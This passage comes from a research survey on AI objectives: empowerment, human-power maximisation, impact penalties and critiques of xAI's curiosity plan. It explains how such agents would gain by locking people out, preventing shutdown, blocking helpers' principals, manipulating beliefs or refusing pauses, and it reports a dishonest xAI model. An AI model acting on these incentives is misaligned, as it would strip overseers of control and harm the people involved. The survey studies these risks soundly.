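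Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make other AI safer, for example by generating varied attacks to test it, and they don't ask for a general halt to this research. They would allow more freedom in art and games, where failures do little harm, and less in medicine, robotics and science. They answer the objection that limits may be ineffective or stifle useful work by arguing that studying the risks early can prevent both harmful failures and hasty regulation. They differ from Hughes and colleagues mainly on timing. Sheth and colleagues want the safety work done before deployment, while Hughes and colleagues want safety and capability research to advance together.

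Hughes and colleagues also suggest borrowing penalties for side effects from reinforcement learning. A coding agent confined to a sandbox can cause few side effects outside it. If an agent acts in the world, such a penalty requires a way to measure what the agent's actions have made impossible, for itself or for the people around it.

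## Maximising the options open to an agent or to people

A measure of what has become impossible also measures what is still possible, so it can be used as a reward or a penalty. Researchers have rewarded agents for keeping their own options open and for increasing other people's. They have also penalised agents for changing the options that existed before the agents acted, which restrains them without giving them an open-ended goal.

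### Agents that keep their own options open

When Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, they argued that it could help almost any creature survive, because it gives immediate feedback and needs no knowledge of the whole world. A bacterium that feeds on sugar lives longer where sugar is plentiful, so it can reach more places. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money has more choice of nearly everything. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) quotes this argument and lists experiments in which agents maximised approximations of their own empowerment. In simple grid worlds, these agents moved to the centres of rooms, used keys, blocked off lava and escaped from predators.

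Wissner-Gross and Freer described a similar drive in physical terms in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They simulated objects under a force

F = T · ∇S

where S is the entropy of all the paths the system could take over a fixed stretch of time, ∇S points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the push. Under this force, a particle in a box drifts to the middle, and a cart swings a hanging pole upright and keeps it balanced. The force responds to every path open to the system, whereas empowerment counts only the differences that an agent's own actions make.

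A small example shows why an agent with such a drive gathers control. Suppose an agent can reach any square in a room of nine, so it can choose between 9 outcomes. If the room has a lamp that the agent can leave on or off, there are 18 outcomes. If the agent also has a key to a second room of the same size, with its own lamp, there are 72, because each of the 18 squares can be combined with four settings of the lamps.

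| Situation | Outcomes the agent can choose between | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One room | 9 | 3.2 |
| One room with a lamp | 18 | 4.2 |
| Two rooms with a lamp each | 72 | 6.2 |
| The same, but a person always sets the lamps last | 18 | 4.2 |
| The same, with that person locked out | 72 | 6.2 |
| The agent is switched off | 1 | 0 |

Every further lamp doubles the number of outcomes, so the agent always gains by bringing one more thing under its control. It also gains 2 bits by locking the person out, because the person had been choosing how the lamps ended up. If the person can switch the agent off, the agent gains even more by preventing that. None of this requires hostility, and the score has no term for or against the person.

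Agents with other goals have some of the same incentives. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) summarises a theorem that Turner and colleagues proved in 2019. If one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to equivalent futures plus others, then the second action is more likely to be the best one for most ways of drawing a reward function at random. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same useful means.

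An agent can also raise its empowerment without gaining any power over the world. If the measure counts what the agent's sensors register, a mirror raises empowerment by letting the agent control much of what it sees. In a text-based world, a command that repeats whatever the agent types gives nearly the highest possible empowerment. Cannell recommends counting states of the world instead, and most of the work below does so.

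### The proposal that an AI maximise people's options

Cannell wants to use instrumental convergence to benefit people. He writes that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us". Describing everything people value is hard, and their values will change. But if power is useful for almost any long-term goal, as this idea holds, an AI can help people without knowing their goals.

He expects that a very capable AI would learn a model of the world that includes itself and other agents, and could estimate how much power each has. An altruistic AI would then differ from a selfish one only in whose power it maximised. Any technical obstacle to empowering people would also be an obstacle to a selfish AI.

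The argument depends on a claim about planning, which Cannell writes roughly as follows:

as β → 1, plan(sum over t of βᵗ · P(wₜ)) ≈ plan(sum over t of βᵗ · V(wₜ))

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is how much a person values it, P is how much power the person has in it, and β is the discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient person. The claim is that for a patient enough person, the best plan for gaining power is nearly the same as the best plan for getting what they value.

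Saving money illustrates the idea. Suppose savings grow by 5 per cent a year, and in 50 years' time one person wants to build a concert hall, another to climb mountains and a third to endow a hospital. All three should save now, and each 100 they put aside will grow to about 1,150. Until they want to spend the money, a helper could give them all the same good advice without asking what it was for.

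The formula goes further than the theorem that Franzmeyer and colleagues summarise. Under that theorem, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour having more options, all else being equal. Franzmeyer and colleagues state that this isn't guaranteed for any particular agent. Cannell accepts that the convergence holds only for some values, and that it fails for someone who wants to die.

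He also concedes that an altruistic AI would start by increasing its own power, because that would help it to empower people later, so for some time it would act and talk like a selfish one. He suggests examining the AI's internal workings and testing it in isolated simulations, where altruistic and selfish AIs would begin to behave differently sooner.

### Spending options as well as keeping them

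The most persistent objection is that people want power to use it, and doing so often depletes it. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, distinguishes people's final goals, such as love, beauty and fun, from the power that helps achieve them. An AI that wants people to end up as powerful as possible shares their interest in gaining power but not in spending it on those goals.

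In the savings example, suppose the AI's score each year is the amount the person will own the following year. Spending 100 lowers that score by 105, whether in the first year or the fiftieth, so the AI would never favour building the concert hall. Byrnes points out that an AI which always aims for people to be powerful later never aims for them to be free to act now, since they might then give up their later power.

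Such an AI might also forbid choices that narrow a person's future. Commenters on Cannell's essay give the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let someone tie them to a tree. One commenter, JenniferRM, asks what the AI would do if she decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. She adds that the problem also arises in less extreme cases, because the AI would object to any choice that left her with fewer than the maximum number of options.

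One of Cannell's replies is that many choices that seem to spend power really convert it from one form into another. The submarine trip costs money but provides knowledge and a good story, which helps socially. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception, because it simply exchanges long-term power for pleasure.

His main answer is to use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title says "almost". The AI would learn what people want in the short term, which he thinks is much easier to model, and how they weigh the present against the future. But the AI then needs a date or a schedule that separates the short term from the long term. As another commenter notes, if the cutoff is too early the AI will be short-sighted, and if it is too late the AI will never let people spend anything.

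Cannell also suggests a fixed date. If an AI were built to maximise people's power in 2048, its objective wouldn't depend on how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this removes the specific problem he raised. It works because the objective ends in 2048, so it is no longer open-ended. Before then, the AI would still prefer people to save, and it could still do better on its objective by changing them in ways that made them more powerful in 2048.

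Cannell admits that an AI devoted only to one person's empowerment would never want that person to give up, even if the person wished to die. He considers this the right result because he thinks nearly everyone with such a wish would rather be free of the suffering behind it. Another commenter replies that several countries permit euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice. Cannell's defence also relies on what the person would want on reflection, which is the kind of judgment about values that his proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

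### Fun for its own sake

Byrnes also objects that people value fun, beauty and friendship for themselves, not as means to power, even if these values are part of human nature because they helped people's ancestors gain power. Cannell thinks most of what people value comes from empowerment, with sex and reproduction as the main exceptions, and gives the example that video games are fun because players feel a growing sense of control.

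Even if Cannell is right about the origin of fun, a strong optimiser could separate fun from power. Byrnes imagines an AI that sets up automatic contracts that manage cooperation better than trust and friendship do. If people also lost the feelings behind trust and friendship, they might be more powerful, but Byrnes would still count that as a loss. He suspects that the future with the most human power might be a universe full of machinery that builds more machinery.

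Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thinks Cannell repeats the mistake Schmidhuber made when he expected an AI rewarded for compression to make music. People first wanted friends and good health for other reasons, and only later noticed that these also gave them power.

Cannell answers that the AI would also have a model of people's short-term wants and a cautious definition of "humanity", which would stop it from changing people too much. He says any successful scheme needs such a definition, since an AI could otherwise redefine people to suit itself. That may be so, but then only these additions would protect friendship, because nothing in the reward for power does.

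It is also hard to define which changes to a person count as empowerment. Byrnes imagines an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give the person on Tuesday or brainwashing the person to pursue power more ruthlessly. Either could leave the person more powerful from Tuesday onwards. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. This makes brainwashing less useful, but an AI could do both. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* treats this as an unsolved problem for the whole approach, because people's goals are partly unsettled and nobody has found a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them.

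Another objection is that empowerment measures how much information a person's actions carry into the future, whether or not the person can make use of it. An AI could put someone in front of a box that encrypts every keystroke and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each sequence of keys would produce a different universe, so the person would have enormous empowerment but wouldn't know which keys to press to get what they wanted. Cannell notes a milder case: some sequence of characters that anyone could type today would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and the formula already counts that wealth as theirs. He suggests counting only the actions that a person could realistically work out.

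### Helping without knowing the goal

Experiments on far smaller problems show that rewarding a helper for another agent's options can work. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

reward = ordinary reward + c · (the person's empowerment)

The ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on empowerment.

In their grid test, heavy blocks surround a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. They ran 100 trials with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps. With the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side, the results were:

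| Assistant | Success (%) | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100 | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55 | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50 | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100 | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100 | 1.91 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither moved again. An assistant that maximises empowerment avoids wrong guesses because it doesn't infer a goal, but it takes nearly twice as long as one that chooses correctly between two possible goals. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

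Du and colleagues then tested people on Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's inputs. It earned a reward for successful landings but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so as a rough substitute they simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied.

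Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with this bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. Players also said the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They reported a greater sense of control too, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions asked. The bonus led the copilot to steady and slow the craft, which sometimes reduced the player's control over left and right movement.

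The results depended heavily on c, the weight on the reward for options. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, because a craft in the air can go in more directions than one on the ground.

A commenter on Cannell's essay cites this as evidence that maximising human empowerment is not safe. Cannell replies that a badly chosen setting can spoil any learning system, and that the game is too short. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve more options than hovering until the fuel ran out. He is right about that case because running out of fuel is fatal. But if the craft could hover safely forever, a longer horizon wouldn't give the copilot a reason to land.

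### When a helper blocks the way

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the importance of the horizon directly. Their helper learns from watching another agent, the leader, and needs neither the leader's goal nor a simulator. They measure the leader's choice in three ways:

- the number of states the leader can reach in n steps
- the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which gives less weight to states it is unlikely to reach
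- the entropy of the leader's next action, which is quickest to calculate

The calculation of entropy over n steps holds the helper's own actions fixed, because otherwise the helper could raise its reward by moving unpredictably.

In one grid, the leader is trying to reach an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In another, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow passage, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried looking 1, 3 and 12 steps ahead, with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7 for later rewards.

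At the higher discount factor, the helper opened the door and stayed clear of the passage when its horizon was long, but stood at the entrance and kept the leader out when its horizon was short. A dead end offers few choices, so the helper protected the leader's options by keeping it from its goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that constraining the objective might prevent this.

They also ran the method from *AvE* on these grids with horizons from 1 to 12. It opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 but left the passage clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 passed both tests. Testing only the door would not have revealed that horizons of 3 to 5 failed the passage test.

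In larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used the entropy of the leader's next action to measure how much choice it had. In a game where two agents must stand on opposite sides of an apple to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and the pursuers caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's reward. The researchers think this is because the measure of choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it.

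A test without spatial movement gave similar results. The helper distributed three kinds of resource between two agents, each of which wanted only two of the three kinds. When it gave out resources at random, the agents failed to consume what they wanted 34 per cent of the time. The failure rate was 8 per cent when the helper was trained on the agents' own rewards and 7 to 8 per cent when it maximised their choice.

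These are good results for a helper that doesn't know what anyone wants, but the entropy of the leader's next action is a questionable measure of freedom because it is high when the leader is undecided. A leader who has ten open doors but firmly prefers one scores close to zero, so a strong optimiser might raise the score more by making the leader indifferent than by opening another door.

### One person's options at another's expense

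These tests included nobody besides the helper and the person it assisted. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager gains flexibility and the rest of the team loses it, although nobody told the assistant to take anything from them.

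They measure a person's influence by the information that the person's actual actions carry into the state H steps later:

E = I(actions over H steps; state after H steps)

Unlike full empowerment, this takes people's behaviour as it is instead of looking for the most informative behaviour. Let J be the discounted sum of E over time. The bystander's loss is then

loss = J(bystander, with a reference assistant) − J(bystander, with the trained assistant)

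The reference might be an assistant that acts at random. If the loss is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which this must happen. Suppose that, compared with the reference, the trained assistant makes 10 extra moves that help the user and each take at least 0.5 bits from the bystander. If its other behaviour restores no more than 3 bits to the bystander, the bystander loses at least 2 bits overall. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, and it does not show how often assistants learn to make such moves.

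To find out, they built a set of grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. Both people head for goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids, depending on its abilities and objective.

Changing the assistant's objective changed the rate greatly on the same grids, so the layout alone didn't determine the result. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, which suggests that a suitable objective could let an assistant help its user with less harm to others. However, the simulated people followed fixed rules, and real bystanders might push the boxes back, complain or avoid the place.

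### Limits on the pursuit of human power

A designer could add the bystander's influence to the assistant's reward, but would then have to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for an AI that affects many people. The AI softly maximises a total of their long-term power that penalises inequality between them.

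*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out how to build such an objective step by step:

1. For each person and each goal they might have, estimate how well the person could achieve it from the present state.
2. Combine these estimates over all goals to get the person's power.
3. Combine everyone's power into a total for the present moment.
4. Combine the totals for all later moments along one possible course of events.
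5. Combine the results for all the courses events might take.

The AI has no other task. It needs a model of how people would act in pursuit of each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goals they have. This handles the encrypting box well. People who can't predict what the keys do can't achieve much with them, so the first step gives them little power, even if they could produce many universes. It also excludes the cryptocurrency fortune that nobody knows how to claim.

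The third step determines what happens to bystanders. Suppose an AI can give two people powers of 9 and 1, or 4 and 4. Under a simple sum, the unequal outcome scores higher, 10 to 8. One way to penalise inequality is to score each person as −1 divided by their power and add the scores. The unequal outcome then scores −1.11 and the equal one −0.5. Raising the first person's power from 9 to a million improves the unequal outcome only to about −1, so no gain for the first person can make up for leaving the second with a power of 1.

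This score also limits the value of further gains, because it can never exceed 0. Doubling both people's power from 4 to 8 adds 0.25, and doubling it again adds 0.125. The AI can always raise the score by continuing, but the gains soon become small.

Soft maximisation means that the AI favours better actions without always taking the best one. A common rule, which an entropy bonus also produces in language model training, gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β · value), where a higher β means stricter maximisation. If two plans are worth 10 and 9.9, an AI with β at 1 chooses the better one only 52 per cent of the time. This helps when the estimates contain small errors, because the AI doesn't rely entirely on a difference that may not be real. It helps much less with large errors. If the AI wrongly values a disastrous plan at 100 and the alternative at 10, it will choose the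 disastrous plan practically every time, even with β at 1.

Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes, based on their analysis of typical situations and a learning experiment in a grid world. They consider it possibly safer than an AI that maximises an ordinary reward, and still very useful. They also expect some less welcome behaviour, which might include manipulating people's beliefs, refusing to let anyone pause or destroy it, becoming much more powerful than individual people, or moving power from some people to others.

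Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power. But the AI would be relying on its own estimate of that total. They warn that faults in training could give the AI a convenient but false picture of how people behave, which they compare to wishful thinking. An AI with such a picture could refuse to be paused just when people had good reason to pause it. They call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings, for which a grid world is no substitute.

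### Charging an agent for changing what it could achieve

A designer can also keep an ordinary task as the objective and use options only to limit how the agent carries it out. Turner and colleagues did this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) because designers often specify a reward wrongly and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already made the right goal impossible to achieve.

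Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards R₁ to R_N alongside its task reward R. For each auxiliary reward, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn in the long run if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. The agent pays for changing these amounts compared with a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · [|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, a₀)|] / [Q₁(s, a₀) + … + Q_N(s, a₀)]

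Dividing the penalty by the amounts available under the baseline keeps it on a stable scale when the auxiliary rewards are positive. The weight λ stays fixed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that a larger λ makes the agent more conservative.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a tool. A short route pushes a heavy box into a corner for good, and a longer one goes round it. There are two auxiliary goals, one of which needs the box, and the robot could earn 5 on each if it did nothing. The short route reduces one of these to 0, which is a relative change of 5/10, or 0.5. The long route changes them slightly, by 0.1 and 0.3, for a relative change of 0.04. The task reward is 1 by the short route and 0.9 by the long one. Treating each route as a single action gives:

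| λ | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | Short route |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0 | Long route |
| 30 | −14 | −0.3 | 0 | Nothing |

At λ = 0.1 the penalty is too weak to save the box, and at λ = 30 the robot is too cautious to do its job. Any λ between about 0.22 and 22.5 produces the behaviour the designer wanted. A designer who starts with a high λ and gradually lowers it will see the careful route before the one that ruins the box. This works only because a careful route exists. If pushing the box were the only way to reach the tool, the robot would do nothing at any λ above 2 and would ruin the box at any λ below 2.

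Turner and colleagues compared several versions of their method with a method that preserves the reachability of states, on a range of grid worlds, and report that theirs did well. They also found that the auxiliary rewards didn't have to reflect what the designer cared about. According to the summary reprinted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated rewards produced "conservative, effective behavior". This is probably because many goals depend on the same few things, such as an unbroken box and a working robot, so an action that ruins one of them changes many of the amounts at once.

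The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. If an action would raise both amounts in the example from 5 to 50, the relative change would be 9, and at λ = 1 the robot would need a task reward above 9 to justify it. The agent with two rooms and two lamps earned a reward for locking the person out. This rule would penalise it for doing so, as long as the auxiliary goals involved the lamps.

However, the amounts describe what the agent could achieve, not what people could. Yang and colleagues point out that measures of this kind can miss a bystander's loss of influence. If an assistant takes over opening a door that a person used to open themselves, the door may open just as often and the assistant may be able to achieve as much as before, but the person now depends on the assistant to get through.

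## The proposal to make AI safe by making it maximally curious

Rewarding an AI for keeping people's options open is one way to avoid writing down what people value. Elon Musk proposed another when he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. He planned to make its models "maximally curious" and truth-seeking (Fortune, 2023). He thought an AI that only wanted to understand the universe would favour humanity, because the universe is more interesting with humanity in it.

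### The argument

Anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Musk also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after the video game character who is Luigi's opposite. An AI that has learned exactly what good behaviour is has also learned what the opposite is, and a small disturbance might flip it from one to the other. Making an AI curious seems to avoid both problems, because it doesn't require taking a side in moral disputes.

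Fortune quoted Musk as saying that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting than humanity. If so, a curious AI that destroyed humanity would lose the most interesting thing it had to study, so it would have a reason to keep people without anyone having to define harm or rights.

Musk called the proposal his best idea for AI safety and said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the best-known reply.

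### Later versions, and what xAI trains for

In late 2025, Musk listed truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important ingredients for AI, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025). In January 2026, he wrote that the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were to be "eternally curious" about deeper truth and to appreciate beauty, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*.

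Musk gave a fuller version of the argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists and is intelligent, so it would want intelligence to last, grow and take more forms. It would also want to see where humanity goes, which requires humanity to continue. Musk no longer expected people to stay in charge, because they might eventually have less than 1 per cent of all intelligence. He said the most anyone could do was try to give AI the right values, and that this might not work.

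The company's published documents describe more ordinary methods. In the safety framework that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) states its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". To keep control of its models, it relies on oversight, training against deception and flattery, and tests in closed environments, and it does not list curiosity among these measures.

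The truth-seeking half of the plan has a clearer counterpart in training. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports training for honesty, which the company tests with 1,000 questions that check whether a model states its real beliefs under pressure to lie. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes reducing the reward according to how serious another language model judges an undesirable behaviour to be. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new name, mentions "human and synthetic reward signals" but does not specify whether any of them rewards curiosity.

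xAI has not always kept to its own limits on dishonesty. According to a LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company released a coding model in 2025 with a measured dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, a week after publishing a framework with a threshold of 50 per cent. In the model card, xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect many people to use a coding tool as a general assistant.

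### More interesting than rocks, but perhaps not than everything else

An AI that maximises interest would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy, not just with rocks or with nothing, as Musk does. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, also on LessWrong. Alexander asks whether intelligent lizard-people might look more interesting after the AI had studied human life for a thousand years.

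When Patel raised the objection, Musk answered that eliminating humanity would bring only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and would lose all the information associated with humanity. This is a better argument than the comparison with rocks, because it weighs what the AI would gain against what it would lose.

Suppose, for illustration, that n things of the same kind have a total interest of ln(1 + n), so each extra copy adds less than the one before. Eight billion people then have a total interest of 22.8. If the AI already has a million identical robots, turning everyone into ten thousand more robots would add only 0.01 and lose the 22.8, so the AI keeps the people.

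However, Mowshowitz objects that the AI could make its robots different from each other. Ten thousand robots, each the only one of its kind, score 0.69 apiece and about 6,900 together, far more than humanity's 22.8. The formula also gives the AI a reason to keep only a few people. Eight million people score 15.9, so removing 99.9 per cent of humanity lowers the score by 6.9, and ten new kinds of robot would make up for that.

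A defender could reply that Jupiter has plenty of matter and that the AI might run out of ideas before it ran out of material. That could protect people for a long time, but only while the AI had other material that was easier to use than they were.

### What a curious AI might do with people

Even an AI that kept people alive because they interested it might not treat them well. Alexander notes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then replace society with simulations that use fewer resources.

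If a maximally curious AI began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn how they behave and move on to something else, because past discoveries would stop earning reward, as they do in novelty search.

Musk told Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them instead. This is weak evidence that curiosity protects anyone. Many people who support such reserves care about the animals for their own sake, and people have also put chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity.

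A stronger reply is that interference spoils the observation, so an AI that wanted to know what humanity would do by itself would have to leave it alone. But this would protect only one undisturbed society, and an AI with enough resources would probably want to run experiments as well.

### Defining interest and training it in

Mowshowitz notes that Musk switches between two goals, understanding the universe and watching interesting things happen in it. These can require opposite actions. Suppose an AI is scored on how well it understands a room, and loses a point for each of the room's 1,000 bits of information that it doesn't know. It can bring its penalty to zero by studying the room or by emptying it, and emptying it may be quicker.

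Alexander imagines an AI that destroys the solar system so that no fact about it remains unknown. He also imagines one that bans children, because it is curious only about things that already exist and children would complicate them. A goal of leaving nothing unknown isn't open-ended, since it would be complete once the world was empty.

Rewarding complexity has the opposite problem, because random noise is more complex than people by some measures. A curious agent stays in front of a noisy television for the same reason. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would give their highest score to something people find very boring. Yudkowsky's encrypting device is an example.

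Even a good definition of curiosity would not guarantee that training produces an AI with that goal. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. In Alexander's example, an AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It passes every test of curiosity, but it may have learned the goal that leads it to empty the solar system.

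Musk responded to this kind of worry that future training will test AI against reality, because nobody can fool physics. If an AI makes an error in a rocket design, the rocket blows up. Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also got their physics right, and that an AI could get physics right while lying to people. Musk also wants "debuggers" that trace a mistake or a deception to its source inside the network. Such tools would help whatever goal an AI was given, so they aren't a reason to choose curiosity.

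Yudkowsky and Soares criticise Musk's plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. They cite Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well founded. The episode shows that a simple instruction can go badly wrong, but it is weak evidence about a model trained from the start to value truth.

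They also argue that, even if training succeeded, a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to discover truths.

Alexander adds that developers can practise on an AI that follows orders, because it is already useful. He doubts that a maximally curious one would help much with office work. xAI's products support his doubt. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking", but the company marketed it for coding and similar work. Training a model for such jobs gives xAI little practice in making curiosity safe.

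### What can be said for the plan

Alexander considers understanding the universe an admirable goal, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. He agrees that programming one group's morality into an AI feels creepy, and warns that it could permanently prevent moral progress. He would like an AI to eventually reason about morality for itself, starting from good principles in human literature.

But Alexander argues that by making an AI curious, Musk would still be choosing what it should want, and he couldn't later reverse that choice. Alexander also sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis, and he has never seen it flip to praising them. If the effect were real, it could just as easily turn a curious AI into one that preferred moon dust to people.

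Another defence is that curiosity might fail less badly than a dull fixed goal. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips would have no lasting use for people, whereas a curious one might keep some of them, or at least records of them, and would go on making discoveries. Musk told Patel that consciousness is what matters, and that it would be good for intelligence to continue, ideally including human intelligence. Someone who shares this view might reasonably prefer the curious AI.

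However, a curious AI need not be conscious or care whether anything else is. It could also be worse than a paperclip maximiser, because it might have a reason to keep people alive and suffering. Alexander suspects that the goals closest to good curiosity are unusually bad, though he calls this speculative.

The defence matters most if people are going to lose control anyway. In August 2026, Landymore reported in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, citing *The Information*, that Musk had told employees that losing control was inevitable and that his company therefore had to build such AI first. Landymore thinks this makes no sense, but it makes some sense if the first builder can choose the AI's values. The builder would then have to get them right the first time. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger's alternative, an international ban on developing superintelligence.

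### Limits that might repair it

A designer could add human welfare to the AI's objective with a weight w, forbid harm, or use human judgement to define what counts as interesting. The invented scores below compare the first two options. The AI's total score is interest plus w times welfare.

| What the AI does | Interest | Human welfare | Total at w = 2 | Total at w = 200 | Allowed under a rule against harm |
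|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 100 | 50 | 200 | 10,100 | Yes |
| Experiments on them | 300 | −100 | 100 | −19,700 | No |
| Replaces them with something else | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |

With no weight on welfare, the AI prefers experiments to leaving people alone. A weight of 2 reverses that preference, but only a weight above 198 stops the AI from replacing people. If the AI later invents a replacement with an interest of a million, the weight has to be nearly 20,000. Weighting welfare gives the AI a reason to care how people fare, which curiosity didn't, but no fixed weight is safe if interest can grow without limit and welfare can't. The penalty in Grok 4.20's training has the same general form, although xAI subtracts it from a different kind of reward.

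A rule against harm protects people no matter how interesting the alternatives become. The designer has to decide what counts as harm, and preventing births is a hard case. If the rule allows the AI to prevent births, it could do so, wait for humanity to die out, and then use the Earth as it liked. If the rule forbids any risk to anyone, the AI can do almost nothing. Writing the rule therefore requires some of the moral choices that Musk hoped to avoid, but fewer than a complete account of a good life would. People who disagree about how to live can still agree that an AI shouldn't kill or torture them.

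Defining interest by human judgement, as OMNI does when it chooses tasks, would make the AI's discoveries more worthwhile. It would exclude random noise. It would also exclude the scenario Alexander imagines, in which an AI grows a trillion human fingers because it finds that fingerprints are the most complex part of us. But people also find wars and disasters interesting, so this definition wouldn't stop the AI from causing them. If the score depended on living judges, the AI would have a reason to keep a few people alive, and perhaps to alter them so that they found everything interesting.

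An objective based on what people would approve of, instead of what interests them, could exclude cruelty. The approval requirement would then protect people, and curiosity would only help the AI choose among approved actions. A designer would probably want both a rule against harm, which does more to protect people, and a human definition of interest, which does more to make the exploration worthwhile.

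All of these repairs depend on training the AI to follow them, which Alexander says nobody can yet do reliably. He would first train an AI to follow orders. Musk could then order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. This would let people correct a bad definition after the AI had started acting on it. It would also give power to whoever issues the orders, which Alexander thinks would be less dangerous if many people had their own AIs.

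## The proposal that AI maximise the diversity of states of the universe

A writer who posts on LessWrong as Ryo starts from the pessimistic assumption that people may end up building a maximiser, an AI that pushes one quantity as high as it can. In *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, Ryo argues that the least harmful quantity for it to maximise would be the diversity of states of the universe, including past and future states. Unlike Musk's plan, which would reward an AI for understanding the universe, this would reward it for variety in the universe itself, whether or not the AI learned anything from it.

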